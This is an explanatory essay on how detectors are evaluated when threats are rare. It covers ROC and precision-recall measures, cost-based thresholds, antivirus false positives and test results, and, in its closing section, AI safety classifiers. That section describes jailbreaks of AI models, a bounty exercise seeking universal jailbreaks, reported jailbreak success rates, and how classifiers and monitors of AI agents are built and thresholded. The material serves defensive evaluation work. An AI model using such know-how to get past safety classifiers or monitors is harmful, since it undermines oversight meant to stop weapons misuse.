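In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' conclusion that the precision-recall area is simply the better measure when one class is rare. They prove that the ROC area and the precision-recall area differ in which ranking mistakes they weight most heavily. Suppose a harmless item scores just above a threat, and an improved detector swaps them. The ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the pair lies, while the precision-recall area rises more if the pair has high scores.

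The precision-recall area therefore suits a team that can check only the few most suspicious items. It is much less suitable for a team that fears misses, because it gives the least weight to the threats with the lowest scores, which matter most to that team. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing detectors by this area can favour groups of people in which positives are more common, at the expense of other groups. They are right that rarity alone doesn't determine which measure to use, but their argument doesn't make the ROC area a good guide to how many alarms will be false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early oesophageal cancer, points out that neither area shows the burden of false alarms by itself.

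A more direct method is to fix a low false-alarm rate and report the detection rate at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests detectors of malicious instructions to AI models and reports detection at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It does this because most prompts in real traffic are harmless, and blocking too many of them can make a safeguard unusable.

A classifier that is more accurate overall can catch fewer harmful items when few false alarms are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested safety classifiers, separate systems that judge whether requests to an AI model, or its answers, are harmful. One classifier wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items on average, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. When the threshold was tightened to allow at most 1%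 false alarms, it caught 13.8%. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at the same limit. Reasoning had pushed nearly all the scores towards 0 or 1, so mistakes scored as extremely as correct answers and no threshold could separate them.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for some uses. Malware detection often requires 0.01% or less, according to Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. Using models that estimate their own uncertainty, they raised the detection rate from 69% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 on a large industrial dataset.

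Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many harmless items. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless items, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless items with no false alarms. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which shows only that its false-alarm rate was probably below about 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean a precision of about 2%.

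### The threshold that costs least

All of these measures compare detectors, but none determines where to put the threshold. That requires a cost for each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Let r be the probability that an item is a threat once the detector has examined it. Raising an alarm then costs (1 − r) × F on average, and staying silent costs r × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

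r/(1 − r) > F/M

By Bayes' theorem, r/(1 − r) is p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, which gives the rule:

raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × F/M

The first factor on the right reflects how rare threats are, and the second reflects the harm done by misses and false alarms. The evidence required is stronger when threats are rarer and weaker when they are more harmful.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, with misses and false alarms equally harmful, the rule flags an item only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 99,999. If a miss is a million times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1. The rule then flags an item with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, even though such an item is five times as typical of harmless material as of threats. The table applies the rule to the alarm system with a d′ of 2.6.

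| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 0.09% | 1 in 200 million | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32% | 0.11% | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 90% | 9.7% | 0.009% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 34% | 0.003% |

The share of harmless items flagged under the last row's rule depends on the detector. The better alarm system would flag one-third of them. The weaker one, with a d′ of 1.05, would flag 95%, because its output rarely shows that an item is safe enough to ignore.

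Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. He supposes that annoying an honest customer with a refusal costs the bank $20, stopping a fraud is worth $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%, so no single threshold is right for both.

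Elkan also shows how to correct a detector's probabilities for a new base rate, which matters because developers often train on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless items. If such a detector gives an item a 99% chance of being a threat, the likelihood ratio is 99, so the real chance is about 0.1% where only 1 item in 100,000 is a threat.

### When a miss would be a catastrophe

The cost rule leads to the main objection to any fixed requirement for precision, which is that a detector whose alarms are nearly all false can be the best choice if a miss is harmful enough. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains panic attacks this way. Suppose an animal uses 100 calories to flee and loses the equivalent of 10,000 if it fails to flee from a lion. It should then flee from any noise with at least a 1% chance of having come from a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights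 will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for the faintest noise worth fleeing. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

The same holds for the better alarm system in the table. Among a million items, ten are threats. If a miss costs as much as a million false alarms, the threshold with 63% precision misses nearly all ten threats, which costs as much as about 10 million false alarms. The threshold with 0.003% precision produces about 339,000 false alarms and misses 0.14 threats on average, for a total cost equal to about 480,000 false alarms. Requiring most alarms to be real would therefore raise the total cost about twentyfold.

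Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue against Axelsson's approach. They say a detector should be judged by its expected cost, rather than by its false-alarm rate, its distance from some goal or the area under its ROC curve. They worked through a detector similar to one from the DARPA test, assuming that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. With 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, as in that test, the loosest of the detector's five settings had the lowest expected cost. It caught 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions, which works out to a precision of 24%. The strictest setting would have a precision of 66% but cost about 40% more, because it caught only 60% of intrusions.

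They also found that the detector is useless when intrusions are too rare or too common. If fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion, the officer should ignore every alarm, because even at the strictest setting more than 500 alarms would be false for each real one. If more than 7 in 1,000 sessions are intrusions, the officer should treat every session as an intrusion, because too many of the sessions that raise no alarm would be intrusions.

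This is a sound objection to using one precision target everywhere. Developers of AI models use the same reasoning when they block some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones. But the cost rule assumes that someone acts on every alarm and that the cost of each false alarm doesn't depend on how many there are. Both assumptions fail when alarms become very common.

Reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms. At ten minutes each, the 339,000 false alarms per million items would take about 56,000 hours. If reviewers have time for only 100, the best they can do is check the 100 highest scores, which would catch about 13% of the threats with the better alarm system. Treating a miss as a million or a billion times worse than a false alarm doesn't increase that share unless it leads someone to hire more reviewers. A system that blocks items automatically avoids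 this limit, but its false alarms then block users' harmless items.

Those users can leave or switch the detector off. Chegini and colleagues warn that a safety classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests would worsen the service for millions of people and could drive them away. Losing users can also cancel the gain in detection. The better alarm system catches 61% of threats at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 99% at a rate of 34%. If the extra false alarms led 40% of the people it protects to turn it off, it would catch fewer threats overall than at the 1% rate, assuming threats are spread evenly across everyone it protects.

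Nobody knows the cost of a catastrophe with much accuracy. If estimates of M range from a thousand to a million times F, the best false-alarm rate for the better alarm system ranges from 0.11% to 34%, which is too wide to be much help in setting the threshold. Even ordinary costs are hard to establish. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share theirs, and that a false alarm costs more than the officer's time if the investigation slows down the computer for everyone else.

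People also make the mistake of measuring costs from different baselines. In a widely used loan dataset that Elkan criticises, the cost of refusing a bad borrower is 0 and the cost of refusing a good one is 1. Elkan argues that these costs should be equal because the bank has the same amount of money after refusing either borrower. The dataset counts the profit missed by refusing a good borrower as a cost of 1, but counts earning that profit as 0.

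Uncertainty about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm does not justify going back to a precision target, because the target also implies a ratio between the two. Setting the better alarm system to a false-alarm rate of 0.11% at this base rate implies that a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. It is better to state that ratio so that others can dispute it.

M should also include only the harm that an alarm would prevent. Nesse's rule assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. If an alarm prevents the harm only one time in ten, because the response comes too late or the attacker has another route, the benefit of raising it is a tenth as large and the evidence must be ten times stronger to justify it.

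Small harms can also add up to a large one. A needless block may delay one person by only a minute, but at a false-alarm rate of 34%, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day would block 34 million of them. The cost rule counts these harms if F is set correctly. But people may set F to zero because each false alarm seems trivial, and the rule then flags everything, which puts the detector at the upper end point of its ROC curve, where it gives no information.

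### Attackers who adapt

The calculations so far treat threats as if they arrived at random, like diseases. An attacker can try again after failing, and may need to succeed only once. If the detector catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − dⁿ

A detector with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one of 100 attempts. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 9.5%, and keeping it below 1% requires a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000.

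Such low miss rates come with many false alarms. To raise its detection rate from 99% to 99.9%, the better alarm system would have to raise its false-alarm rate from 39% to 69%. Repeated attempts strengthen the case for a loose threshold, because each miss is more likely to matter, but they also show that a loose threshold can achieve little by itself.

Attempts are rarely independent in practice. If an attacker repeats an attempt exactly, a detector with fixed rules will give the same result each time, so the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula implies. At a 99% detection rate, however, 100 attempts would raise about 99 alarms, and a defender who connects those alarms to one person can respond before an attempt succeeds.

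The detection rate in the formula is usually too high, because developers measure it on attacks they already know. In the DARPA test, detection fell sharply on new attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of AI agent sessions and tested them on another, all five did no better than guessing, with ROC areas between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the five had reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection, but it had largely learned wording that the makers of that collection reused in their attacks.

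A monitor that had not been trained on either collection, a language model that checks whether each action serves the user's request, scored 0.93 on the second. Some detectors therefore carry over to new material, but at a 2% attack rate about nine in ten of that monitor's alarms would still be false.

False-alarm rates measured on old material can also be wrong. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from one detector to imitate agents using unfamiliar tools, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

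Antivirus products have the same difficulty with new threats. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one. A test that used only the later scans would have credited those products with catching files they had all missed when the files were new.

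## Antivirus heuristics: catching unknown malware at the price of false positives

Antivirus companies use heuristics to catch new malware such as the EMBER2024 files, which every product missed at first. A false alarm can do more harm here than at Axelsson's imagined site, because an antivirus product usually blocks, quarantines or deletes the file before anyone has checked whether the alarm was right.

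### How a heuristic engine scores a file

A simple heuristic engine works on the same principle as the more complicated commercial ones. It first reads the file without running it and records static features, such as whether the code is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted so that a scanner can't read it. It then runs the program in an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no harm, and records its behavior. Each feature has a weight, and the engine raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

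If each weight is the logarithm of a feature's likelihood ratio, adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios. The invented figures below use base-2 logarithms, so each extra point doubles the odds that the file is malware.

| Feature | Share of malware with it | Share of clean files with it | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed code | 64% | 8% | 8 | 3 |
| Starts running from an unusual part of the file | 24% | 6% | 4 | 2 |
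| Decrypts hidden code and runs it | 48% | 3% | 16 | 4 |
| Sets itself to start with Windows | 40% | 5% | 8 | 3 |
| Alters other programs | 32% | 1% | 32 | 5 |

A file with all five features scores 17, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 131,000. If one file in 100,000 is malicious, this file has only a 57% chance of being malware.

Even that figure is too high, because the features overlap. A packed program has to unpack itself before it can run, so a file with the first feature usually has the third too, whether or not it is malicious. If the third feature adds no information, the likelihood ratio drops to about 8,200 and the chance of malware to 7.6%. An engine that simply adds the features' weights counts the same evidence twice.

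Suppose a new virus has every feature except starting with Windows, so it scores 14. A game's updater is packed to deter copying, decrypts itself and alters the game's programs, so it scores 12. A threshold of 13 flags only the virus, a threshold of 10 flags both, and a threshold of 15 flags neither. Products that offer low, medium and high sensitivity are letting users choose between thresholds like these.

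Default heuristic settings used to vary a good deal between antivirus products. In *On-demand Detection of Malicious Software* (2009), the Austrian testing organisation AV-Comparatives noted that Kaspersky's heuristics ran on low by default, Avira's on medium and Command's on high. Command also had a maximum mode, but it raised too many false alarms to be recommended.

In the same report, Sophos raised 5 false alarms at its default setting. With an option that also flagged "suspicious" files, it would have raised about 68 and caught about 20,000 more malware samples. The main test set held nearly 1.3 million samples, so detection would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, from 89.6% to roughly 91%.

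At its default setting, Sophos caught about 230,000 samples for each false alarm. Turning on the option added about 320 samples for each extra false alarm. The extra alarms were therefore about 700 times weaker as evidence of malware, regardless of how many clean files the testers used. AV-Comparatives didn't consider this a big problem, because Sophos sold to companies whose administrators would probably want to know about the flagged programs anyway. Home users would have had more trouble judging them.

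### Generic signatures

Many detections fall between an exact signature and a heuristic. As AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* explains, virus writers learned to make polymorphic viruses, which change part of their code to escape exact signatures. Vendors responded with generic signatures, which ignore the parts that change and match the code the variants share. A generic signature can catch a variant that no one has captured, as long as the variant still contains the shared code.

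The number of false alarms a heuristic raises depends on whether harmless programs also contain the code it looks for. David Harley, a security researcher who worked with a major vendor for more than a decade, explains in *Spotlight on security* that vendors have long benefited from recognising packing tools, or packers, that only malware used. If legitimate developers use the same packer even rarely, the signature flags their programs too. Suppose a packer appears in 1% of malware. If no clean file uses it, a match proves that the file is malicious. If 1 clean file in 10,000 uses it, the likelihood ratio is only 100.

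Testers at AV-Comparatives built harmless installers with the scripting language NSIS, using official open-source projects, and several antivirus products flagged them as malicious.

The detection names in the 2009 report suggest that all three methods produce false alarms. Of Avira's 24 false alarms, 10 had names marking them as heuristic, 5 had names ending in "Gen", for generic, and 9 had more specific names. Two of the 24 involved files from rival antivirus companies.

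### One computer with 100,000 clean files

Suppose a computer holds 100,000 clean files and one malicious file, which the product always catches.

| False-alarm rate | Clean files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

A false-positive rate of 5% would make an antivirus product unusable, though it might look good in a research paper. G DATA's *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022) gives the example of the Windows folder, which holds roughly 500,000 files in Windows 10. At that rate, the product would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them.

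Karsten Hahn, the malware analyst who wrote the article, once made this mistake himself. For a master's thesis in 2014, he wrote a heuristic based on oddities in the structure of program files and tested it on 49,814 clean and 103,275 malicious files. When he asked an Avira analyst what false-alarm rate would be acceptable, the analyst said zero.

At one setting, the heuristic caught 98.47% of the malware and flagged 8.81% of the clean files. At the setting with the fewest false alarms he could get, it caught only 37.80% of the malware and still flagged 0.17% of the clean files. On the computer with 100,000 clean files, the first setting would raise 8,810 false alarms and the second 170. The stricter setting made each alarm about 20 times stronger as evidence, raising the likelihood ratio from 11 to 222, but even 222 is far too low for a product that deletes files.

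Hahn cites Axelsson's false positive limit of 1 in 100,000 and argues that antivirus products need a lower rate because they act automatically. Axelsson's figure was for intrusions at one small site, so it doesn't apply to files. Hahn's better argument is that even at 0.001%, a product would flag five clean files in the Windows folder, and losing the wrong one could stop the computer from starting.

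That calculation assumes false alarms fall on files at random. But a vendor can get copies of the Windows files and check its rules against them before release. Most of the remaining false alarms should therefore fall on files the vendor has never seen, and a single average rate doesn't show this.

Hahn also explains why a heuristic that catches little malware can still be useful. Antivirus products combine several layers of detection, and one layer can catch what another misses. If five layers each caught 40% of malware independently, together they would catch 92%. That figure is optimistic, because malware that evades one layer may evade others in the same way. But a false alarm from any one layer is usually a false alarm for the whole product. If each layer wrongly flagged a different 0.001% of clean files, the product would flag 0.005%. Even a layer that detects little therefore needs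 a very low false-alarm rate.

### Tests on frozen products

AV-Comparatives ran retrospective tests to measure how well heuristics catch unknown malware. It stopped updating the products on a set date, then had them scan malware that first appeared after it. No product could have an exact signature for those samples, so any detection had to come from heuristics or generic signatures.

In an early version of the test, the products went three months without updates. In 2007, the columnist William Jackson called the results disappointing. He concluded in *For virus detection, don't write off signatures* that heuristics alone were less reliable than up-to-date signatures, and that better detection would probably mean more false positives or slower scans.

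In a test published in May 2009, AV-Comparatives ran products frozen on 9 February against malware from the following week. Avira had the highest detection rate, 69%, followed by Microsoft with 60%, according to Softpedia's *Windows Live OneCare Bests Kaspersky Symantec McAfee Nod32 BitDefender*. But Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that AV-Comparatives marked Avira down for false positives and gave its highest grade, Advanced+, only to Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET.

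In the February half of the test, Avira raised 24 false alarms, Kaspersky 14, ESET 13 and Microsoft 2 on the same clean files. The organisation had just begun to lower awards for false alarms, and any product with more than 15 lost a grade.

Avira caught 9 more of every 100 new threats than Microsoft but raised twelve times as many false alarms, so an alarm from Microsoft was about ten times stronger evidence of a real threat. Avira's result was partly due to its own request that the testers set its heuristics to high. Its customers got medium by default, so its score is a poor guide to what most of them experienced.

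The next retrospective test, in November 2009, had a similar outcome. It used more than 23,000 samples, all from a single week in August. Icrontic's *AVIRA takes crown in AV accuracy* reports that Avira detected 74%, G Data 66%, Kaspersky 64% and ESET 60%. Avira had 21 false positives and again missed the top grade, which eight other products received. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) lists five more products that lost a grade because of false positives, including McAfee and Sophos.

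Icrontic defended Avira by saying that its 21 false positives amounted to a rate below 0.00001%. A rate that low would require a collection of more than 210 million clean files.

The test had changed by 2014. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* froze the products on 7 March and tested them on 1,200 common new samples, one from each variant. The products had no access to their vendors' online services. If a scan missed a sample, the testers ran it to see whether the product would block it based on its behaviour. The false-alarm figures come from the related test in March.

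| Product | New malware stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98% | 3 |
| Kaspersky | 97% | 9 |
| ESET | 90% | 1 |
| F-Secure | 88% | 5 |
| eScan | 85% | 4 |
| AVG | 74% | 9 |
| Fortinet | 66% | 2 |
| AhnLab | 57% | 16 |

The products that stopped the most malware didn't have the most false alarms, and AhnLab did worst on both counts. This is consistent with the trade-off, which applies to changing the threshold of a single product. A product with better features or more data can beat another on both counts. Differences of two or three false alarms could easily be due to chance. Vendors chose whether to take part, so the table may leave out some weaker products.

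Some of the scores also depended on the user. eScan stopped 851 samples (71%) by itself and asked the user what to do about another 348. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for those, which brought eScan's score to 85%. Asking the user avoids wrongly deleting a clean file, but it relies on someone who usually knows less about malware than the vendor.

The testers also checked the behaviour blockers against 200 popular software packages and found no additional false alarms. With so few packages, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

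### When the false alarm is on a common file

The best-known antivirus false positive came from McAfee. On 21 April 2010, the company released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many background services, for a virus called Wecorl. The error affected Windows XP with Service Pack 3, and AV-Comparatives describes computers that restarted endlessly. McAfee quickly replaced the update, but many of the broken computers couldn't download the replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

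McAfee said that the error had affected less than 0.5% of its corporate customers, though one customer could have thousands of machines. The company promised stricter checks on updates that affected critical system files. It also said it would add a list of known good system files to its online service, so that a bad rule would be less likely to remove them.

Two later false positives differed in how easily the damage could be repaired. In September 2011, Microsoft's antivirus software mistook Google's Chrome browser for a password-stealing program called Zbot. This affected about 3,000 customers, most of whom could simply reinstall Chrome. In September 2012, Sophos's product began to identify updating programs, including its own, as malware. The company could correct the rule within hours, but a computer that had already removed its Sophos updater couldn't receive the correction automatically.

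The harm from a false positive depends on how many computers have the file, how much they depend on it and how easily someone can restore it. If a product wrongly flags 5,000 rare files, each on 100 computers, it causes 500,000 incidents, most of which leave someone without a minor program. A single false positive on a file found on a million computers causes twice as many incidents, and if Windows needs the file to start, each one disables a computer.

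AV-Comparatives disagrees with vendors who argue on these grounds that false alarms on rare files hardly matter. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) sorts wrongly flagged files into five levels of prevalence, from fewer than a hundred users to hundreds of thousands or millions, but the organisation doesn't base its ratings on these levels alone. It reasons that a rule loose enough to flag a rare file might flag a common one next. It also expects a test on any given day to find few false alarms on very common files, because vendors notice and fix them quickly.

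Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. The count of false alarms on rare files is a useful warning of how loose a product's rules are. It doesn't measure the damage done so far, and a product with few false alarms in a test could still disable a million computers the next day. In the 2009 test, Kingsoft had the most false alarms, 66, and some were on files from nearly every version of Windows from 95 to XP.

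Trust matters here too, as it did for Axelsson's security officer. Harley warns that people who lose it may allow real malware to run.

### How vendors reduce false alarms

Before releasing a new rule, a vendor can test it on a large collection of clean files and fix it if it flags any of them. This raises the likelihood ratio of future alarms by removing false alarms on known files, but it doesn't prevent false alarms on programs outside the collection.

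The collection that AV-Comparatives uses for its tests, for example, comes from the computers of volunteers, common program distributions, magazine DVDs and download sites. It contains somewhat more new and widely used files than ordinary computers do, so its tests may understate how often products flag rare ones. Some vendors would like it to contain only common, digitally signed files that they have already approved.

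An allowlist records files that the product should always accept. If an entry identifies an exact file that an analyst has checked, a matching file is extremely unlikely to be malware, whatever the heuristics found. But the next version of the program is a different file and needs a new entry, so G DATA treats allowlists as a last resort. An entry that accepts everything with a certain certificate or behaviour lasts longer, but attackers can steal the certificate or imitate the behaviour. Some programs, such as remote assistance tools, are dangerous only when an intruder installs them.

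File reputation uses a file's history, including how many computers have it, how long it has existed and whether anyone has reported it as malicious. Suppose heuristics give a file a likelihood ratio of 200. If it has been on millions of computers for a year without complaint, and such a history is 10,000 times as common among clean files as among malware, the combined ratio falls to 0.02 and the product should leave the file alone. If nobody has seen the file before, and that is 50 times as common among malware, the combined ratio rises to 10,000. (These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the file's history and its heuristic features are independent.)

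Reputation works because most clean files on a computer are common, but it hurts people who write or use unusual software. If 1% of clean files are rare, and a product flags 0.1% of those and none of the others, its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.001%, but the developer of a rare program faces a rate a hundred times higher. AV-Comparatives regards false positives as inevitable if a product warns about every file that its vendor hasn't yet investigated.

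According to Harley, these developers often learn of a false positive only when customers complain or when they see the result on VirusTotal. Some vendors reply that the file is too rare to justify reworking a complicated rule, or that it doesn't matter because their customers are companies, which don't use games. Others help only paying customers. Even if the vendor allowlists the file, the developer's next release may trigger the same detection.

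Vendors also copy one another's mistakes. Harley recalls an experiment in which Kaspersky created harmless programs, deliberately marked some of them as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Within ten days, 14 other vendors had flagged the same files. Agreement between products is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because their likelihood ratios can't be multiplied as if each vendor had investigated the file independently.

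In the March 2026 false-alarm test, 15 of the 20 products flagged the same clean package, Thinkgrinder. Many of these products share engines, but the 15 still use eight different ones. Vendors may have copied one another's detections, or the engines may have reacted independently to the same odd feature. Either way, a user who saw 15 alarms would have had good reason to think the file was dangerous.

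Cloud lookups let a product check an unfamiliar file against the vendor's current records. The vendor can correct a false alarm without waiting for every computer to install an update, and attackers can't study rules that stay on its servers. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025) points out that a product may raise more false alarms without a connection because it can't check the online allowlist.

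A lookup can also create false alarms, because vendors use it to detect malware as well as to approve clean files. In the February 2009 test, McAfee's online service, Artemis, raised the product's detection rate from 95.2% to 99.1%, but 7 of the product's 13 false alarms had "Artemis" in their names. Even with these false alarms, the testers gave McAfee a higher award than it would have received without the service.

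A vendor can also release an update in stages, starting with a small share of computers. This doesn't change the likelihood ratio of any alarm, but it limits how many machines a bad rule can reach. A vendor that notices the problem when only 1% of computers have the update can spare the other 99%. The first recipients take the risk for everyone else, while the others wait longer for protection against new malware. The vendor must also watch for computers that stop reporting, because a bad rule may have prevented them from starting.

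Machine learning lets a vendor choose its false-alarm rate more directly. The vendor trains a model to score files, runs it on a large collection of clean files and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share score above it. A limit of 0.001% allows 100 false alarms in a collection of 10 million. The model can also learn how features overlap, which a simple sum of weights ignores, so it may catch more malware at the same false-alarm rate. But the chosen rate holds only for files like those in the collection, so unusual software is again more likely to be flagged by mistake.

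### False alarms in 2025 and 2026

AV-Comparatives still tests consumer products for false alarms. The table gives results for selected products in September 2025 and March 2026, the latter from its *Malware Protection Test* (2026). A miss is a malware sample that the product failed to stop, even when the sample ran.

| Product | Misses, Sept 2025 (of 9,995) | False alarms, Sept 2025 | Misses, March 2026 (of 10,000) | False alarms, March 2026 |
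|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| ESET | 0 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| McAfee | 0 | 46 | 3 | 14 |
| F-Secure | 1 | 45 | 2 | 19 |
| Malwarebytes | 12 | 28 | 41 | 23 |
| Trend Micro | 48 | 6 | 91 | 8 |
| Panda | 15 | 85 | 83 | 54 |

The average number of false alarms fell from 23 to 14 between the two tests, but the list of products changed a little, and the testers regularly add and remove clean files. The misses are even harder to compare, because since 2026 the organisation has removed some of the older samples that every product detected.

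Heuristics and machine learning still cause many false alarms. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), 25 of Microsoft's 27 false alarms have names ending in "ml", which marks a machine-learning detection. Of the 45 that Avira raised, 40 have names beginning with "HEUR". Three of Avast's false alarms came from its file-reputation system.

False alarms now decide many of the awards, because most products stop nearly all of the test malware. McAfee stopped every sample in September 2025 but received the lowest grade because of its 46 false alarms. In March 2026, F-Secure and TotalAV missed only two samples each, fewer than any other product, but 19 false alarms each kept them from the top grade. Kaspersky received the top grade with three missed samples and two false alarms. Trend Micro had only 8 false alarms but received the lowest grade because it missed the most malware.

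The trade-off is easier to see in products that share an engine. F-Secure and Fortect both use Avira's engine, and in March 2026 both detected 99.1% of the malware before it ran. After the testers ran the remaining samples, F-Secure had missed 2 and Fortect 5, but Fortect had 10 false alarms and F-Secure had 19. AV-Comparatives explains that products with the same engine can differ in their settings, allowlists and cloud services. If these results are typical, Fortect raises roughly half as many false alarms as F-Secure and misses 3 more samples in 10,000.

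These products' test results don't show that heuristics catch 99% of unknown malware. The testers stopped collecting samples about a month before each test and let the products update, so vendors had time to write signatures for many of the samples. The retrospective tests measured detection of new malware more directly, but the last one on AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* page dates from 2015.

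## Classifiers that block misuse of AI models, and what their error rates imply

Developers of AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training. Some developers therefore add a safety classifier, which can block a request or an answer even if the model would have complied. Like an antivirus product, the classifier acts before a person checks its decision, so its false alarms block users with harmless questions.

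### What a safety classifier examines, and when

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An input classifier checks the whole prompt. An output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off as soon as the score passes a threshold, so a user may see part of an answer.

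Anthropic trained both classifiers, which are language models, on artificial examples. It first wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks. Listing the permitted content was essential for limiting how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests.

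Scoring every token raises the unit-of-analysis problem again, because one false alarm among 1,000 tokens is enough to stop the answer. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by averaging the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word could not trigger a block.

Cunningham and colleagues also had to deal with misleading labels. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the classifier has to judge it token by token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the classifier was most confident of harm. Training then barely penalizes the classifier for giving the opening of a harmful answer a low score,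 but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

### Setting the threshold from a budget of flags

Choosing the best threshold requires knowing the base rate and how bad each kind of mistake is, and developers of AI models don't know either accurately. They can more easily decide how much ordinary traffic they are willing to block, as antivirus vendors do with their collections of clean files. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The developer then measures how many jailbreaks score above the threshold.

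The 0.1% limit applies to the flag rate. Some WildChat users may have asked for something harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be a little lower.

Sharma and colleagues set three limits on their classifiers. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, flag at most 5% of single-turn ones, and add at most 5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Among the pairs of input and output thresholds that met all three limits, the team chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks.

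### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first prototype shows how well a classifier can detect misuse when its developer ignores false alarms. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

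The focus on universal jailbreaks matters because making a weapon takes many steps and an attacker needs correct help with each, so one success among many attempts is not enough. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of success at each of ten steps, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Retrying failed steps raises that chance, and the calculation does not apply to a universal jailbreak, which works at every step.

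The prototype was unusable as a product, so the team widened the list of permitted content, trained on more varied examples and reset the thresholds. They then tested the new version, which covered only chemical weapons, on artificial jailbreaks that included new types of attack. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the jailbreaks worked on Claude alone and 4.4% worked with the classifiers added. The 86% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary jailbreaks succeed, because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed even on a model without safety training.

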